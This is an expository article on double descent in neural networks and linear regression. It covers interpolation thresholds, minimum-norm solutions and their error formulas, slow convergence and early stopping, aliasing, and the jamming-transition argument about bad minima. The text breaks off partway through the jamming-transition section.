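# Double descent in deep learning: why gradient descent finds worse solutions as networks shrink

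## What double descent is, and how training can go wrong

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine learning model's error on new data changes with the model's size. As the model grows, the error falls, climbs to a peak, and then falls again, often below its first low point. The peak tends to occur near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. But Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace its essentials to older work by physicists on the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. In neural networks, the puzzle is easiest to see by shrinking a very large network that works well and training it again in the same way. The smaller network may still fit every training example,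 but it does worse on new ones.

### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input passes through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's width as the number of units in its largest hidden layer (a layer between input and output). With several hidden layers of equal width *W*, the number of weights grows roughly as *W*², so halving the width of a wide network removes about three quarters of its weights. With a single hidden layer, the number of weights grows only in proportion to *W*.

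Training starts from *n* examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, such as an image and its label. A loss function ℓ scores how far the network's output *f*(*x*) lies from *y*, and the training loss is the average score:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *w* stands for all the weights. Training error is a coarser measure, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the same share on examples not used in training.

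Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the training loss. It begins with random weights and repeats one small step many times:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves in the opposite direction. The step size, or learning rate, is η. Calculating the gradient over all *n* examples is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the name SGD only for batches of a single example, but researchers use it more loosely. For example, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran SGD with batches of 128 in *Deep Double Descent*. With any batch size, the update rule uses only the training loss, not the test error.

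### The curve, read from the right

According to classical statistics, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow. A model that is too small underfits, doing badly even on its training data, while one that is too large overfits. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, illustrates this with points from a cubic curve plus a little random noise. A degree-eight polynomial passes closer to the points than a cubic does, but it predicts new points worse because it fits the noise. On this view, the best model is at the bottom of the U, and a model with zero training error is too large.

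The double descent curve keeps the U and adds a second downward slope to its right. At the far right, a very wide network is overparameterised, meaning it has much more capacity than it needs to fit its training set. Its training error is zero and its test error is low. As the network narrows, training error stays at zero for a long stretch while test error creeps upward, so someone watching only the training error would not notice the change. Test error peaks at about the size where the network can barely interpolate, that is, fit the training set exactly or nearly so, wrong labels included. The peak is tallest under label noise, when experimenters deliberately replace some training labels with wrong ones; with clean labels it can flatten into a plateau. Below that size, training error rises above zero and test error falls for a while, down to the bottom of the old U. With further narrowing,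 the network becomes too small and both errors climb.

Adding training data moves a network of fixed size in the same direction, because the same capacity has more to fit. Belkin et al. and Nakkiran et al. recorded such curves in trained networks, and one can calculate the peak exactly for linear models.

### The interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the network size at which a given training procedure first reaches near-zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues made this precise. For them a training procedure *T* is anything that takes a set *S* of labelled samples and returns a classifier *T*(*S*). The term therefore covers the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and whatever else the experimenter fixes in advance. The effective model complexity (EMC) of *T*, for a data distribution *D* and a tolerance ε, is

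EMC_{D,ε}(T) = max { n : E_{S∼Dⁿ} [ Error_S(T(S)) ] ≤ ε }

The EMC is the largest *n* for which the procedure's average training error stays within ε, where the average is over many training sets of *n* examples drawn from *D*. Suppose a procedure can fit at most 30,000 images. It is then far above its threshold on a training set of 5,000, far below it on a set of 200,000, and exactly at it when *n* = 30,000.

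Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that when the EMC is well below *n* or well above it, any change that raises the EMC lowers test error. When the two are close, such a change may help or hurt. They call the hypothesis informal because they have no formal definition of "well below" and chose ε = 0.1 as a rule of thumb. That threshold is generous, since a network that gets one training example in ten wrong still counts as fitting.

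Counting parameters doesn't reliably locate the threshold. Belkin and colleagues expect a network with one output to need at least as many parameters as there are examples to reach it, and a network with *K* outputs to need about *K* times as many. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same figure for the squared loss, but shows that in linear regression redundant features can move the threshold arbitrarily far. In *Double descent* (2025), networks that learned the lowest-energy state of a chain of 12 quantum spins reached the threshold only when they had more parameters than there were training examples, or even possible configurations of the chain.

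The threshold also depends on the dataset and the training procedure, so knowing that a network has fewer parameters than training examples is not enough to place it on the curve. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, label noise, extra samples and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all moved the threshold towards larger networks. Longer training raises the EMC, so it moves the threshold towards smaller ones.

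Huang and Deng instead describe the threshold as the network size below which no setting of the weights reaches zero training error. This size depends only on what networks can represent, so it is the same for every optimiser. It matches the measured threshold only if training finds a fit whenever one exists. Otherwise, the measured threshold is at a larger size, and networks between the two sizes could fit their data, but training doesn't find the fit.

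### Four explanations for a worse small network

When a smaller network ends up worse than a larger one, four different things may have happened.

- **(a) Training stops at a needlessly high training loss.** Weights with a lower loss exist at that size, but gradient descent has settled somewhere it cannot leave. Belkin and colleagues suspect this well below the threshold, where SGD depends heavily on its random starting point.
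- **(b) Training would reach a low loss but converges very slowly.** The loss is still falling when the steps run out.
- **(c) Training reaches near-zero loss but picks a poor solution.** Other weights, in a network of the same size, would fit the training data equally well and do better on new data.
- **(d) No good solution with near-zero loss exists at that size.** Every way of fitting the training set does badly on new data, or there is no way of fitting it at all.

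A single run of fixed length cannot distinguish (a) from (b), but a longer run often can. Both are optimisation failures in the usual technical sense. Jiao and colleagues define optimisation error as the training loss the algorithm reached minus the lowest training loss available to the class of networks. This gap is large under (a) and (b) and close to zero under (c) and (d). If some solutions fit the training data but all of them test badly, (d) is a generalisation failure, meaning near-zero training loss with high error on new data. If no solution fits, the network lacks capacity. Much of the classical theory assumes the optimisation gap is negligible. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021), for example, gives it one remark before turning to the other sources of error.

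Researchers have credited slow convergence with opposite effects. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression without label noise and concluded that slow convergence near the threshold produces the peak. In *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Liu and Flanigan (2023) found that slow convergence removes the peak, which appeared only when the optimiser got the training loss low enough. These results probably do not conflict, because the settings differ. In the noise-free regression, the labels follow the model exactly, so any remaining training error reflects part of the true relationship that training has not yet learned. Liu and Flanigan mostly trained models on random features of handwritten digits. These models cannot express the right answer exactly, and fitting the last of the training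 error makes their predictions worse.

Failure (c) can count as either an optimisation failure or a generalisation failure, depending mostly on what "optimisation" means. Many settings of the weights fit the training data of a large network, and, as Vardi notes, most of them generalise badly. Gradient descent tends to find some of them rather than others. This preference, which is not written into the loss, is called its implicit bias, and Vardi reports the common belief that double descent is a consequence of it. If "optimisation" means lowering the training loss, (c) is a generalisation failure, since the loss is already near zero. If it means everything that the choice of optimiser determines, (c) is an optimisation failure. Peleg and Hein (2024) use the second sense in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They compare networks found by SGD with randomly drawn networks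 that also have zero training error, and count a difference between the two as a bias of SGD. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the choice among zero-error solutions "a statistical question disguised as an optimization question". The least confusing rule is to sort by training loss, which puts (c) with the generalisation failures, though a different optimiser might still fix it.

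The best-known statement of (d) is in OpenAI's summary of the Nakkiran paper. At the threshold, according to OpenAI, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins it. ("One model" means one function, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output.) In wider networks many models fit, including good ones, and SGD finds the good ones "for reasons we don't yet understand". In this account, (d) explains the peak and implicit bias explains the recovery. Its proponents offer it as an intuition, with a theoretical justification only for linear models.

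### What a table of errors can settle

As a made-up example, suppose someone trains one kind of network at four widths on 20,000 images, using the same optimiser and number of steps each time.

| Width | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0% | 8% |
| 64 | 0% | 12% |
| 16 | 2% | 24% |
| 4 | 18% | 20% |

If these single runs are typical, the interpolation threshold falls between widths 4 and 16 with ε = 0.1 and between widths 16 and 64 with ε = 0.01, even though the weights are the same in both cases.

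At width 256 there is nothing to explain, although training may have missed a better solution even there. At width 64 the test error has risen by half, but the training error is still zero, so an unfinished fit cannot be the reason. This seems to rule out (a) and (b) and leave (c) and (d), and the table is consistent with both. Finding a single width-64 network with 0% training error and 8% test error, by any method, would establish (c). Failing to find one would establish much less, because nobody can search every setting of the weights.

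The weights keep changing after training error reaches zero. Vardi describes the simplest case, a linear classifier trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, but its distance from that solution shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. A run that stops soon after reaching zero error may still be far from the solution it was converging to, so what looks like a tendency to find poor solutions may be slow convergence.

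At width 16 the network still misclassifies 400 training images, so strictly all four explanations remain possible. But 400 unfitted images can hardly explain why the test error is double what it was at width 64, and if their labels are wrong, fitting them would probably raise it further. Most of the increase must come from (c) or (d).

At width 4, the network fits the training data far worse than at width 16 but has lower test error, as expected to the left of the peak. Explanation (c) doesn't apply here because it requires near-zero loss, which leaves (a), (b) and lack of capacity. Training ten times as long would test (b), and new random starts and a different optimiser would test (a). If the training error stayed at 18% in all these runs, lack of capacity would be the likely explanation, though proving it would require an argument about which functions a network four units wide can compute.

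## Linear models, where the peak can be calculated

The four explanations for why a smaller network can do worse are easier to separate in linear regression, where we can write down every set of weights that fits the training data, work out which set gradient descent reaches, and calculate its error on new data. A linear model has one weight per feature (a number describing the input). With *d* features and *n* training examples, the interpolation threshold is therefore at *d* = *n*, and shrinking the model means dropping features.

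### Peaks before deep learning

Researchers who had worked on linear classifiers recognised the curve when Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in 2019. The letter *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier examples. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data, plotted test error against the number of examples, and found double descent. Physicists who took up the problem plotted the error against the ratio *n*/*d*, because the error depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the model. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical result, showing that in certain very large models the error improves as soon as the ratio moves away from 1. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at the peak by adding random features to it. In 2000 Duin published double descent curves for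 real data, plotted against the number of features.

These classifiers all used minimum-norm linear regression, which the next part derives. In the same experiments, Duin and Skurichina found no peak for linear support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. So the peak depends on how the model is fitted. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) similarly finds that the positions of the peak and the lowest error depend on the process that generates the data and on the loss function. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes from this history that double descent is hardly a deep learning phenomenon. But Loog and colleagues credit *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-off* (2019) with going well beyond linear regression, to two-layer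 networks and random forests.

### The solution that gradient descent reaches

Put the training inputs into a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *d* columns, and the labels into a vector *y*. With the squared loss, L(w) = (1/2n) ‖Xw − y‖², the gradient descent step is

w_{t+1} = w_t + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − X w_t)

The vector Xᵀ(y − Xw_t) is a weighted sum of the training inputs, which are the rows of *X*. If training starts from *w* = 0, every later *w* is also a weighted sum of the training inputs.

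Now suppose *d* exceeds *n* and no training input is a combination of the others. Infinitely many weight vectors then satisfy Xw = y. Any two of them differ by a vector *v* with Xv = 0, which means that *v* is perpendicular to every training input. Exactly one fitting vector is itself a weighted sum of training inputs:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ y

Every other fit has the form ŵ + v. Since *v* is perpendicular to ŵ, ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖² by Pythagoras' theorem, so every other fit is longer. ŵ is therefore the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient descent reaches a fit if the step size is below a limit set by the data.

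A case with one example and two features illustrates the argument. Let the input be (1, 2) and the label 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits, with length 2.24. The loss has no term for length, so this is a simple case of implicit bias.

If training starts from non-zero weights, though, the part of them perpendicular to the training inputs never changes. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions a frozen subspace. They conclude that a model with more weights than examples should start from small weights, because training cannot remove the part of the initial weights that lies in this subspace.

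### The error at every size

Calculating the exact error requires a model of the data. The standard model has *d* independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and labels y = x·b + noise, where *b* holds the true weights and the noise has variance *s*. Real features rarely meet these assumptions. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026), which proves the theorem again, acknowledges that such features often have little practical use and adopts them "for didactic clarity".

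The excess risk is the average squared error on a new example minus *s*, the error no predictor could avoid. With these features, it equals the average of ‖w − b‖², the squared distance between the learned and true weights. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives it exactly for any *n* and *d*. In 1983, Breiman and Freedman had calculated it only for *d* ≤ *n*.

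- For d ≤ n − 2: s · d/(n − d − 1)
- For d ≥ n + 2: s · n/(d − n − 1) + |b|² (1 − n/d)

Below the threshold, least squares returns *b* plus an error that comes only from the noise. The average squared length of that error is *s* times the sum of the *d* diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹, and for Gaussian features each entry averages 1/(n − d − 1).

Above the threshold, the test error has the same kind of noise term, with *n* and *d* swapped, plus a bias term. The bias arises because the *n* training inputs span only *n* of the *d* dimensions, and gradient descent learns nothing about the part of *b* outside them. The inputs point in random directions, so on average they capture a fraction *n*/*d* of the squared length of *b* and miss the rest.

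With *n* = 100, *s* = 1 and |b|² = 1, the formulas give:

| Features *d* | Noise term | Bias term | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | ≤ 0.01 | infinite |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 1000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

The infinite entries are averages over all possible training sets. Any one training set gives a finite error, but very large errors occur often enough to make the average infinite.

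### Why the error blows up

The singular value decomposition splits *X* into separate directions in weight space. Each direction has a singular value σ, which measures how far the training inputs, taken together, extend along it. Along each direction, least squares returns the true weight plus a noise term divided by σ.

Suppose the training inputs extend only 0.01 along some direction, and noise has shifted the label by 0.5. To fit the shifted label, the weight along that direction has to be off by 0.5/0.01 = 50. New inputs extend about 1 unit along the same direction, so their predictions are wrong by about 50. The noise term, summed over all directions, is s Σᵢ 1/σᵢ², and a single tiny σᵢ can dominate the sum.

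For large Gaussian matrices, the smallest non-zero singular value is close to |√n − √d|. With *n* = 100, that is about 2.9 at *d* = 50, 0.5 at *d* = 90, 4.1 at *d* = 200 and 22 at *d* = 1000. The data have a small but non-zero spread along some directions only when *d* is near *n*. With few features, there are enough examples to cover every direction well. A model with very many features has directions that the data miss completely, but these add nothing to the noise term because the weights never move along them.

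This calculation helps distinguish explanation (c), in which gradient descent picks a poor fit, from (d), in which no good fit exists. Above the threshold, any weights that fit the noisy labels exactly must differ from *b* by a vector that reproduces the noise on all *n* training examples. The shortest such vector has an average squared length of s · n/(d − n − 1), which equals the noise term. So no method of choosing an exact fit can achieve a smaller average squared distance from *b*.

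At *d* = 102, the minimum-norm solution has an excess risk of 100.02, and the best possible exact fit has 100. At *d* = 110, the figures are 11.2 and 11.1. (d) is therefore the right description at the peak, where even the best exact fit is barely better than the one gradient descent finds. At *d* = 1000, some exact fits have an excess risk near 0.1, but gradient descent finds one with 1.0, which is a case of (c). The better fits agree with *b* in directions on which the training data carry no information, so nobody could pick them out without already knowing *b*.

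### Whether the second descent wins

In the table, the error at *d* = 1000 only falls back to its level at *d* = 50, and a model with ten features does better, with an excess risk of 0.11. Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error is always below the threshold when the features are independent and the model has every feature it needs. If the signal |b|² is no larger than the noise *s*, every model above the threshold does worse than predicting zero for everything. With a stronger signal, some models above the threshold beat predicting zero, but they still do worse than the best models below it. With |b|² = 5 and *s* = 1, the second descent reaches its lowest excess risk, about 3.5, at *d*/*n* = 1.8, compared with 5 for predicting zero and 1.0 for a model with half as many features as examples.

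The comparison is a little odd, because each row of the table is a different problem. The label depends on 50 features at *d* = 50 and on 1000 at *d* = 1000. Shrinking a real model keeps the problem the same but removes some of the features that matter. Belkin, Hsu and Xu study this case, where the label depends on *D* features and the model gets only *p* of them. The missing features act as additional noise, and the formulas still hold if we replace *s* with *s* plus the sum of the squared weights of those features. A larger model leaves out fewer features, so it has less of this noise.

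Their example has *D* = 100, *n* = 40, |b|² = 1 and noise variance 0.04. The errors below are calculated from their formula and include the noise variance. In one column the features enter in random order, and in the other the most useful enter first, with squared weights falling as 1/*j*². They call this order "prescient" because it requires knowing in advance which features are most useful.

| Features used *p* | Random order | Best features first |
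|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 38 | 26 | 1.9 |
| 42 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, the largest model is the best, and there is no first descent because the error rises from *p* = 0. When the best features are added first, the error with all 100 features is more than five times the error with 14, so the classical advice to stop adding features well before the peak is right. Belkin, Hsu and Xu think image and speech recognition resemble the random case, with a great many individually weak features.

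Hastie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that misses a gradually smaller share of the signal as it grows. If that share shrinks slowly enough and the signal is stronger than the noise, the lowest error lies beyond the threshold. They also study features that are noisy readings of the same few hidden quantities. In that case the error keeps falling as *d* grows past *n*, because each new feature measures those quantities again. Of these models, this one behaves most like a wide neural network.

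The peak at *d* = *n* appears in nearly all of these variations. The test error to the right of the peak depends on which features the small model lacks, so we can't use a linear model to predict whether a wide network will outperform a small one without making assumptions about the data.

### How long gradient descent takes

The analysis so far assumes that gradient descent runs until it converges. Along a direction with singular value σ, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by 1 − ηλ, where λ = σ²/*n* is the corresponding eigenvalue of XᵀX/*n*. The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to 1/λ for the smallest non-zero λ. For large Gaussian matrices, that λ is close to (1 − √(*d*/*n*))², so 1/λ is about 12 at *d*/*n* = 0.5, 380 at 0.9 and 40,000 at 0.99.

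The small singular values that amplify the noise also slow training in their directions. A larger step size cannot fix this, because training diverges when the step exceeds a limit set by the largest eigenvalue. The number of steps needed therefore grows with the square of the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of *X*. The condition number is about 6 at *d*/*n* = 0.5, 38 at 0.9 and 400 at 0.99.

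Kuzborskij and colleagues built their account of double descent on this. Suppose the labels contain no noise and gradient descent takes *T* steps from starting weights w₀. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^{−x},

excess risk ≤ (1 − ηλ)^{2T} ‖b − w₀‖² + (12/√n)(√(ln d) + √x)(‖w₀‖² + 2‖b‖²)

where λ is again the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The part with 1/√n has no peak at *d* = *n*. The part with *T* does, because λ is nearly zero there. Putting the Gaussian value of λ and a step size of 0.05 into the factor (1 − ηλ)^{2T} gives:

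| *d*/*n* | 1/λ | Factor after 1,000 steps | Factor after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 380 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 40,000 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 420 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |

(Zeros stand for values below 0.000001.) The factor is peaked, the peak narrows as training goes on, and for any fixed *d* the factor eventually disappears. Kuzborskij and colleagues therefore attribute noiseless double descent to optimisation alone. The exact formulas also show no other cause, since with *s* = 0 and unlimited training the excess risk is zero up to the threshold and rises smoothly beyond it. A noiseless peak is thus a case of explanation (b), slow convergence.

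The bound is loose, however, because it multiplies the whole distance from w₀ to *b* by the factor for the slowest direction, and most directions converge much faster. In the Gaussian model with *s* = 0 and |b|² = 1, the actual excess risk at *d* = *n* after 1,000 such steps is about 0.06. At *d* = 1.1*n* the bias term alone is 0.09. So slow convergence produces a bump in the optimisation error, but the total error in this model has no peak. Kuzborskij and colleagues saw a peak in the total error of their simulations, which used 20 examples and up to 100 features. Whether a peak appears presumably depends on details such as how the features and the true weights scale with *d*.

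Label noise adds further terms to the bound, including 4s/(nλ²). This term grows with the amount of noise, and more training cannot remove it because it does not contain *T*.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also checked whether the same eigenvalue matters in real networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer, up to about 5,000 units wide, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and separately on 1,000 images of clothing. They treated the hidden layer's outputs as the features of a linear model. The smallest eigenvalue dipped near width 1,000, where the number of hidden units equals the number of examples, and test error had a small peak in the same place. The dip was there before training and persisted through 100,000 steps, although training kept changing the features. Networks with three hidden layers had a deeper dip and a higher peak. This is a correlation, and they offer it as a conjecture,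 but it is what one would expect if the last layer of a network behaved roughly like a linear regression on the layers below.

### Why stopping early hides the peak

Slow convergence can also hide a peak, as Liu and Flanigan found, and Advani and Saxe have a formula that contains both effects. They let a linear model learn from noisy examples produced by another linear model. With true weights of average squared size 1 and a start from zero, the test error after training time *t* is

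E(t) = s + (1/d) Σᵢ [ e^{−2λᵢt} + (s/λᵢ)(1 − e^{−λᵢt})² ]

Time is in units that depend on the learning rate, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues for the *d* directions, some of them possibly zero. In each direction, the term e^{−2λt} is the error from signal the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks during training. The other term is the error from noise the model has fitted, and it grows towards s/λ. Without label noise, only the first term remains, so slow directions add error only because the model has not finished learning them. Label noise can make the error in a slow direction large once the model has fitted it, because s/λ is large when λ is small.

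With *s* = 0.2, a direction with λ = 0.0025 contributes 1 to the sum before training, 0.99 at *t* = 5, 4.5 at *t* = 100, 67 at *t* = 1000, and 80 with unlimited training. An ordinary direction with λ = 1 is almost fully trained by *t* = 5, when it contributes 0.2. Stopping at *t* = 5 therefore captures nearly everything that can be learned from the data and avoids almost all of the increase from the direction with small λ. The peak appears if training continues to *t* = 1000.

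Advani and Saxe plotted the error against the ratio of examples to weights for training times from 5 to 1000, and the spike at a ratio of 1 grew as training went on. They also compared stopping at the best moment with using the best possible penalty on large weights, which no method can beat under their Gaussian assumptions. The two errors differed by less than 3%, with the widest gap near the threshold. So good weights exist even for a model of exactly the critical size. They don't fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent passes close to them on its way to weights that do.

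In the same model, the time needed to reach a given low training loss grows only with the logarithm of the label noise level. This makes it hard to tell from the training curve that a model has begun to learn noise.

### The aliasing account

A newer explanation doesn't use random matrices. It comes from *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design* (Transtrum, Hart and colleagues, 2025), which began as a preprint, *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024). The paper borrows the idea of aliasing from signal processing. When a fast oscillation is sampled too rarely, the samples look like those of a slow oscillation.

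Transtrum and colleagues suppose that the true function is a sum of infinitely many basis functions, of which the model includes only some. Noise counts as part of what the model leaves out. Write *A* for the matrix of modelled functions evaluated at the training points, *B* for the same matrix of unmodelled functions, and A⁺ for the minimum-norm (pseudo-) inverse of *A*. The fitted weights are then

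fitted weights = A⁺A · (true modelled weights) + A⁺B · (true unmodelled weights)

The error has three sources. First, a small model lacks functions that it needs, and this error shrinks as the model grows. Second, the data do not determine all the weights of a large model. This is the bias term described earlier, and it grows with the model. The third source is aliasing, in which A⁺B turns the unmodelled part of the signal into errors in the modelled weights. Aliasing is largest where *A* has tiny singular values, typically at the threshold.

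For the Gaussian model this adds little to the earlier calculation, since the missing features of Belkin, Hsu and Xu already behaved the same way. But *A* and *B* do not depend on the labels, so one can find the sizes at which error could peak before collecting any labels. The account also explains why error need not peak at the threshold. The discrete Fourier transform fits exactly as many coefficients as there are data points, so *d* = *n*, yet engineers routinely use it on noisy signals. It works because its matrix has equal singular values, so no weak direction amplifies the noise. In a model of the energies of metal alloys, Transtrum and colleagues found peaks well to the left of the threshold and none that the threshold explained.

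Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, tested the same mechanism on real measurements. They reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from a few sensors, using 100 typical patterns as the unknowns and up to 200 sensors as the data. They tested all 16 combinations of sensor placement (careful or random) and the presence or absence of signal outside the 100 patterns, measurement noise, and a penalty on implausible solutions. A spike in error appeared, usually near 100 sensors, only when there was unmodelled signal or noise and no penalty. Without unmodelled signal or noise, 100 sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. The formula also implies that an engineer with as many sensors as patterns may do better by removing some sensors.

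### What a linear model leaves out

Hastie and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches a best fit from any starting point. The squared loss of a linear model is convex, shaped like a bowl or a trough, so it has no local minimum with a higher loss than the lowest point. Explanation (a), in which training gets stuck at a needlessly high loss, is therefore impossible in every model above. The peak in these models comes from noise and slow directions, but because (a) could not occur in them, this is not evidence against (a) in a neural network.

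The guarantee is easily lost. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together and still computes a linear function, but its loss is non-convex. Advani and Saxe found that such networks, with a single output and small starting weights, still learn much as the simple model does, direction by direction and with the same frozen subspace.

Nonlinear networks also learn their features. Hastie and colleagues describe a precise link between networks and linear regression, but it holds only under "lazy training", when a network is so wide that its weights barely move from their starting values. This approximation is reasonable for some very wide networks and weakest for small ones, whose hidden layers have to change a good deal before they fit anything.

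## Why small networks get stuck: counting parameters and constraints

The linear models in the previous section cannot test explanation (a), in which training gets stuck at a needlessly high loss. In a neural network, gradient descent might stop in a dip in the loss far above the lowest point. In 2018 and 2019 a group of physicists argued that this can happen only when the network has few parameters for the number of training examples. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) presents the argument, and *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) applies it to test error.

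### Training examples as constraints

A box of soft particles that repel each other only when they overlap has zero energy while there is room for all of them. Above a critical density, some must overlap, so the energy becomes positive and the particles jam into a solid. In the analogy with neural networks, the weights correspond to the particles' positions, the training loss to the energy, and the number of training examples per parameter to the density.

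This works best with a loss that is exactly zero once the network fits an example well enough. Geiger and colleagues use the quadratic hinge loss for problems with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. In the version of Spigler and colleagues, an example with label *y* and network output *f* has

Δ = 1 − y·f, loss = ½ max(0, Δ)²

If the label is +1 and the output is 1.3, Δ is negative and the loss is zero. An output of 0.4 has the right sign but falls short of the margin, so Δ = 0.6 and the loss is 0.18. Each example therefore puts a constraint on the weights, Δ ≤ 0. The more common cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep drifting and the transition is harder to see. The hinge loss gives similar accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Geiger and colleagues retrained a strong classifier with it three times and got test errors of 3.61%, 3.65% and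 3.82%, against 3.72% with cross-entropy.

In the physicists' notation, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of training examples and N_Δ is the number of unsatisfied constraints. N* is the smallest N at which training reaches zero loss. It is the interpolation threshold with a stricter standard of fit.

### When a bad minimum can exist

The Hessian is the *N* × *N* matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the loss curves in every direction. At a minimum of a smooth loss, no direction can curve downward. For the hinge loss the Hessian splits into two parts, both summed over the unsatisfied examples only:

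H = H₀ + Hₚ, with H₀ = (1/P) Σ ∇Δ ∇Δᵀ and Hₚ = (1/P) Σ Δ ∇²Δ

H₀ never curves downward. Each unsatisfied example adds upward curvature along one direction, so H₀ is flat in at least N − N_Δ directions. Hₚ comes from the curvature of the network's output and curves downward in N₋ directions.

Suppose N₋ is larger than N_Δ. The directions in which Hₚ curves downward and those in which H₀ is flat then add up to more than *N* dimensions, so the two sets must share a direction. The loss can still fall along that direction, so the point is not a minimum. A minimum with positive loss therefore needs N_Δ ≥ N₋.

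Now let C₀ be the fraction N₋/N. There cannot be more unsatisfied examples than examples, so C₀N ≤ N_Δ ≤ P. Bad minima can exist only if N ≤ P/C₀, which gives

N* ≤ P/C₀

If C₀ = ½, for example, a network with 1,000 parameters can get stuck in a bad minimum only if at least 500 training examples are unsatisfied, so it cannot get stuck with a training set of 400.

Most networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. These kinks carry over to the loss, which can have a V-shaped valley along a direction in which the Hessian has negative curvature. If kinks hold the weights in place along βN directions, the requirement weakens to N_Δ ≥ (C₀ − β)N. Geiger and colleagues measured β between 0.21 and 0.25. With β = 0.25 and C₀ = ½, the bound becomes N* ≤ 4P.

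The derivation mixes linear algebra with assumptions and measurements:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A smooth minimum with positive loss needs N_Δ ≥ N₋ | Proved |
| C₀ does not shrink to zero as networks grow | Conjectured |
| C₀ = ½ for ReLU networks | Non-rigorous argument for random data; measured on random data and on digits |
| C₀ ≈ 0.43 for networks with the smooth tanh function | Measured at the end of training |
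| Hₚ has almost no exactly flat directions | Assumed; agrees with measurements |
| Every parameter affects the output | Measured; true except for one direction per ReLU unit |
| β is at most 0.25 | Measured at the transition |

The argument for C₀ = ½ relies on a symmetry. Flipping the signs of the last layer's weights and of all the random labels leaves the loss unchanged, so upward and downward curvature are equally common on average. To extend this result to a single large network, Spigler and colleagues assume that certain averages over the data behave as they would for a generic large random matrix.

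The bound does not hold at every point in weight space, and exceptions are easy to construct. If every unit in one layer is switched off, the output is constant and almost no parameter affects it, so a network of any size is stuck. Two identical inputs with opposite labels also break the argument, since no network can fit both. Geiger and colleagues accept that a very poor starting point can lead to a bad minimum, but they expect the usual initialization methods to prevent this.

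### Shrinking networks until they stop fitting

To locate N*, the physicists began with a network wide enough to fit its whole training set, then reduced the width at fixed depth until training no longer succeeded in the allotted number of steps. They first did this with random points on a sphere, labeled at random. They took 2 million steps with the hinge loss, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They took 1 million steps with cross-entropy, using SGD.

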